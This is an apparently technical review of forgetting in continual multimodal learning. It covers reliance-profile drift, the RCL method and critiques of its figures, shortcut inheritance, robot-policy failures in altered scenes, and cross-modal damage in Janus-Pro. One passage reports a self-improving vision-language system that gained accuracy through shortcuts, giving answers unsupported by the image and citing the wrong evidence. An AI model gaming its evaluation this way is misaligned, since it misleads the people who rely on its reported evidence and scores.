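A model's accuracy without the image depends on the task. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial and open models with and without images. They averaged 57% without the image and 60% with it on multiple-choice questions about microscopy, 34% and 88% on infographics, and 12% and 89% on scanned documents. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it, though answer options made guessing easier. A model that could no longer read documents would soon fail a document test, but a similar loss might not show in its score on a multiple-choice test.

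### Measuring what a model relies on

Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, try to detect such changes by suppressing one part of the input at a time and measuring the effect on the output. They divide each input into channels, such as the image, the question, recognised text and chart elements, which they can suppress by, for example, masking a chart's bars and labels. The sensitivity Δₘ to channel m is the average KL divergence between the model's word-piece probabilities with and without that channel, plus any rise in the loss on the correct answer.

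They then turn the sensitivities into shares that add up to 1, called a reliance profile:

$$r_m=\frac{e^{\Delta_m/0.5}}{\sum_n e^{\Delta_n/0.5}}.$$

If the old model has a sensitivity of 1.0 to the chart and 0.3 to the question, its profile is 80% chart and 20% question. If later training changes the sensitivities to 0.4 and 0.6, the profile becomes 40% and 60%. The drift between an old profile r and a new one r′ is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each with their average r̄:

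$$\text{drift}=\frac12\sum_m r_m\ln\frac{r_m}{\bar r_m}+\frac12\sum_m r'_m\ln\frac{r'_m}{\bar r_m}.$$

Here the average profile is 60% and 40%. The two sums are 0.092 and 0.081, so the drift is about 0.086.

Chen and colleagues define hidden forgetting as a fall in accuracy of no more than 2 points on an old task's test set, combined with an average drift of at least 0.20. They also measure dominant-evidence flips, the share of examples answered correctly both times for which the most important channel has changed. The example above is a flip from chart to question, but its drift is well below 0.20. Even a complete swap from 80/20 to 20/80 gives a drift of only 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 with base-2 logarithms, and the paper doesn't state which base it uses.

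A change in the profile doesn't always mean that the model has started to guess. The trainer suppresses the question by masking its content words, but a model that reads the chart properly also needs those words to know what to look for. The profile also depends on the overall size of the sensitivities. If both halve, from 1.0 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.15, the profile moves from 80/20 to 67/33, even though the chart's importance relative to the question hasn't changed.

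### The pilot study

The pilot trained a model on eight question-answering datasets in sequence. The first four covered science, everyday photographs and outside knowledge, and the others covered text in photographs, book covers, charts and documents. Chen and colleagues compared a plain LoRA adapter with a version that also distilled the previous model's answers on the new data. They split each old test set into slices, such as easy, hard and rare questions, and tested every slice after each later stage.

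Distillation cut the average accuracy drop from 2.72% to 1.57%, but 66.3% of its slices had both a small accuracy loss and large drift, compared with 14.4% for plain LoRA. Distillation therefore seems to protect the model's answers while damaging the way it reaches them.

But the definition counts only slices with a small accuracy loss, so a method can raise its share just by protecting accuracy. Suppose two methods each cause a drift of 0.3 on all 100 slices, but one keeps accuracy within 2 points on 20 slices and the other on 70. Their shares would be 20% and 70% despite identical drift. The pilot doesn't report average drift for either method, so we can't tell from its shares which one changed the model's reliance more.

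A later table on the same stream does report average drift, which was 0.291 for plain LoRA and 0.250 with distillation. Distillation also reduced dominant-evidence flips from 42.0% to 36.1%. The share of hidden forgetting was lower with distillation too, at 52.9% compared with 61.5%, the reverse of the pilot's ranking.

The two sets of results measure drift differently. In the pilot, the profile comes only from rises in the loss, and drift is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The change from 80/20 to 40/60 is a drift of 0.8, four times the pilot's threshold of 0.20. The pilot's threshold is much easier to reach, so it is odd that plain LoRA reached it so rarely.

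The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. Plain LoRA loses an average of 2.72 points in the pilot but 18.6 in the later table. The pilot averages over all later stages, while the table compares each task's best score with its final one, but this is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference. And if 61.5% of old tasks lost at most 2 points, the others must have lost roughly 45 points on average to bring the overall average to 18.6.

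Chen and colleagues report the strongest effects on text, chart and document tasks. But the document dataset comes last in the main training order, so no later training could have changed how the model handles it. They don't explain where the document figures come from. The appendix on the pilot also contains several paragraphs about an unrelated federated-learning method. Hidden changes in what the model relies on are plausible, but these figures are weak evidence of how common such changes are.

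### Training a model to keep its reliance profile

Chen and colleagues propose reliance-constrained continual learning (RCL), which penalises drift during training:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+0.5\,L_{\text{answers}}+L_{\text{reliance}}+0.0001\,\|\phi-\phi^{\text{old}}\|^2.$$

The second term is ordinary distillation, and the last one weakly pulls the adapter's weights φ back toward their old values. For the reliance term, the trainer suppresses the same channels in the previous and current models and penalises the drift between their profiles. The penalty is weaker when the previous model is uncertain or when suppressing any channel barely affects it.

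RCL fits the setting because it keeps no old examples, needs the previous model only until the current task ends, and uses no task label at inference. It takes 1.56 times as much computation as plain LoRA during training, but the same amount at inference.

These results are for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights on the eight-dataset stream. All figures except drift are percentages or percentage points. SEFE varies answer formats and protects large weight changes, while QUAD replays real questions from old tasks.

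| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Drift | Dominant-evidence flips | Hidden forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 48.5 | 18.6 | 0.291 | 42.0 | 61.5 |
| Answer distillation | 50.9 | 16.5 | 0.250 | 36.1 | 52.9 |
| SEFE | 59.4 | 8.1 | 0.173 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| QUAD | 61.9 | 5.8 | 0.159 | 21.6 | 24.0 |
| RCL without the reliance term | 61.7 | 6.0 | 0.184 | 25.9 | 30.4 |
| RCL | 64.1 | 4.2 | 0.106 | 14.8 | 12.9 |

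RCL has the best result in every column, and it did about as well when Chen and colleagues reversed or shuffled the task order. But the reliance term accounts for only 2.3 of its 13.2-point lead in accuracy over answer distillation. Without that term, RCL's formula differs from answer distillation's only by a weak pull on the adapter's weights, yet RCL still scores 10.8 points higher. Removing that pull from the full method lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points. Chen and colleagues don't explain the rest of the gap.

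The other ablations suggest that the choice of what to suppress matters. Masking random parts of the input instead of specific channels gave 62.3% accuracy and 24.8% hidden forgetting. Preserving reliance on the image alone gave 62.9% accuracy and 21.6% hidden forgetting. Removing answer distillation lowered accuracy to 62.2% but raised hidden forgetting to only 17.2%.

On CoIN, RCL's final accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative and 57.2% for joint training. It roughly matched joint training on two other benchmarks. Part of its CoIN lead comes from better learning. Adding back the points lost to forgetting gives an average accuracy of about 69% just after learning each task, compared with 61.4% for plain LoRA. The plain LoRA figures match those in the original CoIN paper, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them.

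RCL's lower drift is expected, since its training loss penalises drift directly. A more independent test compared removing necessary evidence with making harmless changes, such as adding mild image noise or paraphrasing the question. Harmless changes lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with RCL and 5.7 with plain LoRA, so RCL was more stable. Removing evidence lowered accuracy by 18.2 points with RCL, 14.8 with plain LoRA and 12.9 with distillation. Chen and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that RCL makes more use of the evidence, but RCL also started with higher accuracy. If the test used the same questions as the table, RCL lost 28% of its accuracy, plain LoRA 31% and distillation 25%, which doesn't suggest that RCL uses the evidence more than plain LoRA does.

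The table also shows that methods that reduce ordinary forgetting mostly reduce drift too. SEFE and QUAD don't constrain reliance profiles, but both cause much less drift than distillation. On this stream, the usual forgetting score ranks the methods in nearly the same order as the drift score, although the forgetting score can't show whether a particular answer came from the chart.

Like Learning without Forgetting, RCL compares the models only on the new task's inputs. If that task contains only photographs, the trainer has no chart to mask and can't directly check whether the model still reads charts.

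### When the old model already used a shortcut

Preserving an old model's reliance on certain evidence makes sense only if that was the right evidence. If the old model already produced "nuclear" from the wording alone, RCL would train the new model to do the same. Its confidence weighting offers little protection, since a model can assign high confidence to an answer it reached through a shortcut.

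Training that rewards only correct answers can create such shortcuts. In *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026), an automatic method used feedback on three models' answers to revise the harness around them, without changing their weights. In one example, the revised system correctly answered "metal" about a bus but marked a bicycle as its evidence, and it kept answering "metal" however much the image was blurred. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, and 3.8 points of that gain remained when the whole image was blurred.

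Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, tested how shortcuts pass between tasks in image classifiers. In one dataset, most training images of some classes were grey and most images of the others were in colour, so a classifier could use colour as a clue to the class. They trained on a task with this bias and then on one without it. The bias carried over to the second task, and more of it carried over with methods that protected old knowledge more strongly. When the biased task came second, it did more damage to the first task if the method left the model freer to change.

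Chen and colleagues acknowledge that RCL can pass on an old model's biases. They examined 300 correctly answered examples with the highest drift under RCL and found that the old model had used a shortcut in 10.2% of them. This probably understates the problem, because an example in which RCL preserved a shortcut would have low drift and would not appear in the sample. In another 27.6% of the sample, either the picture or the text could support the answer, so a change in reliance was partly harmless.

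An earlier method, from *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues, 2020), has the same weakness. It stores old examples with maps of the image regions behind the model's decisions, then trains the model to keep those maps steady. This reduced forgetting, but if the old model relied on the wrong regions, the training can preserve that error. The method also requires old data.

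A trainer could try to correct shortcuts before using a model as a teacher. Ahmed and colleagues pair each training question with its real image, a blank image and two wrong images, and teach the model to decline to answer when the image is blank or wrong. Across 15 training runs covering ten models, the share of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the models also learned to decline some valid questions. In four runs of one model, this happened for 3.5% to 25% of valid questions. Ahmed and colleagues trained on one mixed dataset, so they didn't test whether models still decline correctly after training on a sequence of tasks.

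### Old tasks in changed scenes

A model can also perform a learned skill well on familiar test items but fail when conditions change. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) tested this on the robot-control model Pi0 in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*. They trained it on four sets of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. After each task, they tested it on all the tasks learned so far, in the original scenes and in altered ones. The alterations affected the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, image noise, the robot's starting position or the wording of the instruction.

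The table gives the success rate just after learning each task, in per cent, and the average drop afterwards, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Task set | Original scenes, when learned | Later drop | Altered scenes, when learned | Later drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different positions | 79 | 2.6 | 52 | 40 |
| Different objects | 91 | −0.5 | 64 | 48 |
| Different goals | 72 | −1.7 | 47 | 42 |
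| Mixed tasks | 56 | −3.6 | 18 | 16 |

After later training, success in the original scenes barely changed, but success in the altered scenes fell by at least three quarters, in many cases to about zero after one or two more tasks. The altered scenes were harder from the start, but Ruiz and colleagues measured each drop from the initial success rate in those same scenes, so the initial difficulty doesn't explain the drops.

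The model still held some of the necessary information. Ruiz and colleagues trained simple linear predictors to read an object's position from the model's internal vectors. Predictors trained on original scenes usually failed on altered ones, but new ones trained on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy. The model may therefore still represent where the object is, but in a form that its action layers can no longer use. This evidence is correlational and comes from one model with one random seed, and a few tests used as few as four scenes.

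Ruiz and colleagues used replay in these runs. They stored 1,000 frames from each old task and filled half of every training batch with them. The stored frames all came from the original scenes, which may have taught the model to retain its skills only in those scenes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a method that stores no old data would perform in altered scenes.

Without replay, Pi0 forgets heavily even in familiar scenes. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found almost no forgetting with the same amount of replay, and Ruiz and colleagues reproduced its results before altering the scenes. With no old data, success later dropped by 70 points on the object tasks and 56 on the mixed tasks. EWC reduced these drops only to 61 and 54 points.

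ConStruct-VL has no comparable test, because its training and test photographs come from the same collections. A model could keep its accuracy on "brown dog" captions for these photographs but lose the ability to judge colours in dim light or in drawings.

### Damage to abilities in another modality

Some models both generate images and answer questions about them. Training one of these abilities can damage another that no old-task score covers. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, studied this with Janus-Pro-7B, which uses most of its network for both abilities. They trained LoRA adapters on Welsh text, medical abstracts or anime-style images, then tested abilities the training did not target.

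A single run of training on Welsh appeared safe because the model's general knowledge, image understanding and image generation stayed almost the same. Its perplexity on unseen Welsh text fell from 40.7 to 9.6. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word piece, and a value of 10 is like choosing evenly among ten options.

They then continued training the same adapter on three tasks, one after another, in two different orders. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on three kinds of text and accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image.

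| Latest training | Welsh | Medical text | General English | POPE, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 87.5 |
| First order: Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 87.0 |
| then anime images | 4,634 | 140 | 230 | 87.3 |
| then medical text | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 87.3 |
| Second order: medical text | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 86.8 |
| then anime images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 81.9 |
| then Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 87.3 |

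In the first order, POPE accuracy was steady at 87.3% after the anime training, but the model could no longer write. Given the start of an English sentence, it produced only blank space. This didn't affect the POPE score, which is calculated by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers and doesn't require the model to write anything. In the second order, the damage was severe enough to lower the POPE score too.

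Training on text afterwards restored the model's general English, but not everything it had learned in the first run. Perplexity on Welsh returned to its original value of about 41, erasing the earlier gain. On medical text, perplexity had fallen from 12.8 to 8.7 in the first run and ended at 10.9, so part of the improvement remained.

Colasurdo and colleagues traced the collapse to the training loss, which constrained image outputs during the anime run but left text outputs free to change. When they cut the learning rate to a fifth, Welsh perplexity still rose to 669, and the model learned the anime style less well. Adding a penalty for departures from the original model's predictions on public English text kept general English perplexity at 13.5 and barely weakened the anime style. Welsh perplexity still rose to 169, because the original model was so poor at Welsh that matching its predictions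 couldn't help preserve the skill. The model from the end of the Welsh run would be a better reference for that skill, but they didn't test this.

New knowledge also barely transferred between modalities. Learning Welsh from text closed only 3% of the gap between how well the model's images matched Welsh prompts and how well they matched English ones. Damage can therefore spread through a shared network more than a new skill does.

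These results come from one model, and most runs used a single random seed, though the collapse recurred when Colasurdo and colleagues repeated both anime runs. Other designs may be less vulnerable. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) compared four models that both understand and generate images, including Janus-Pro, and found less interference in models that keep more of their weights separate for each modality.
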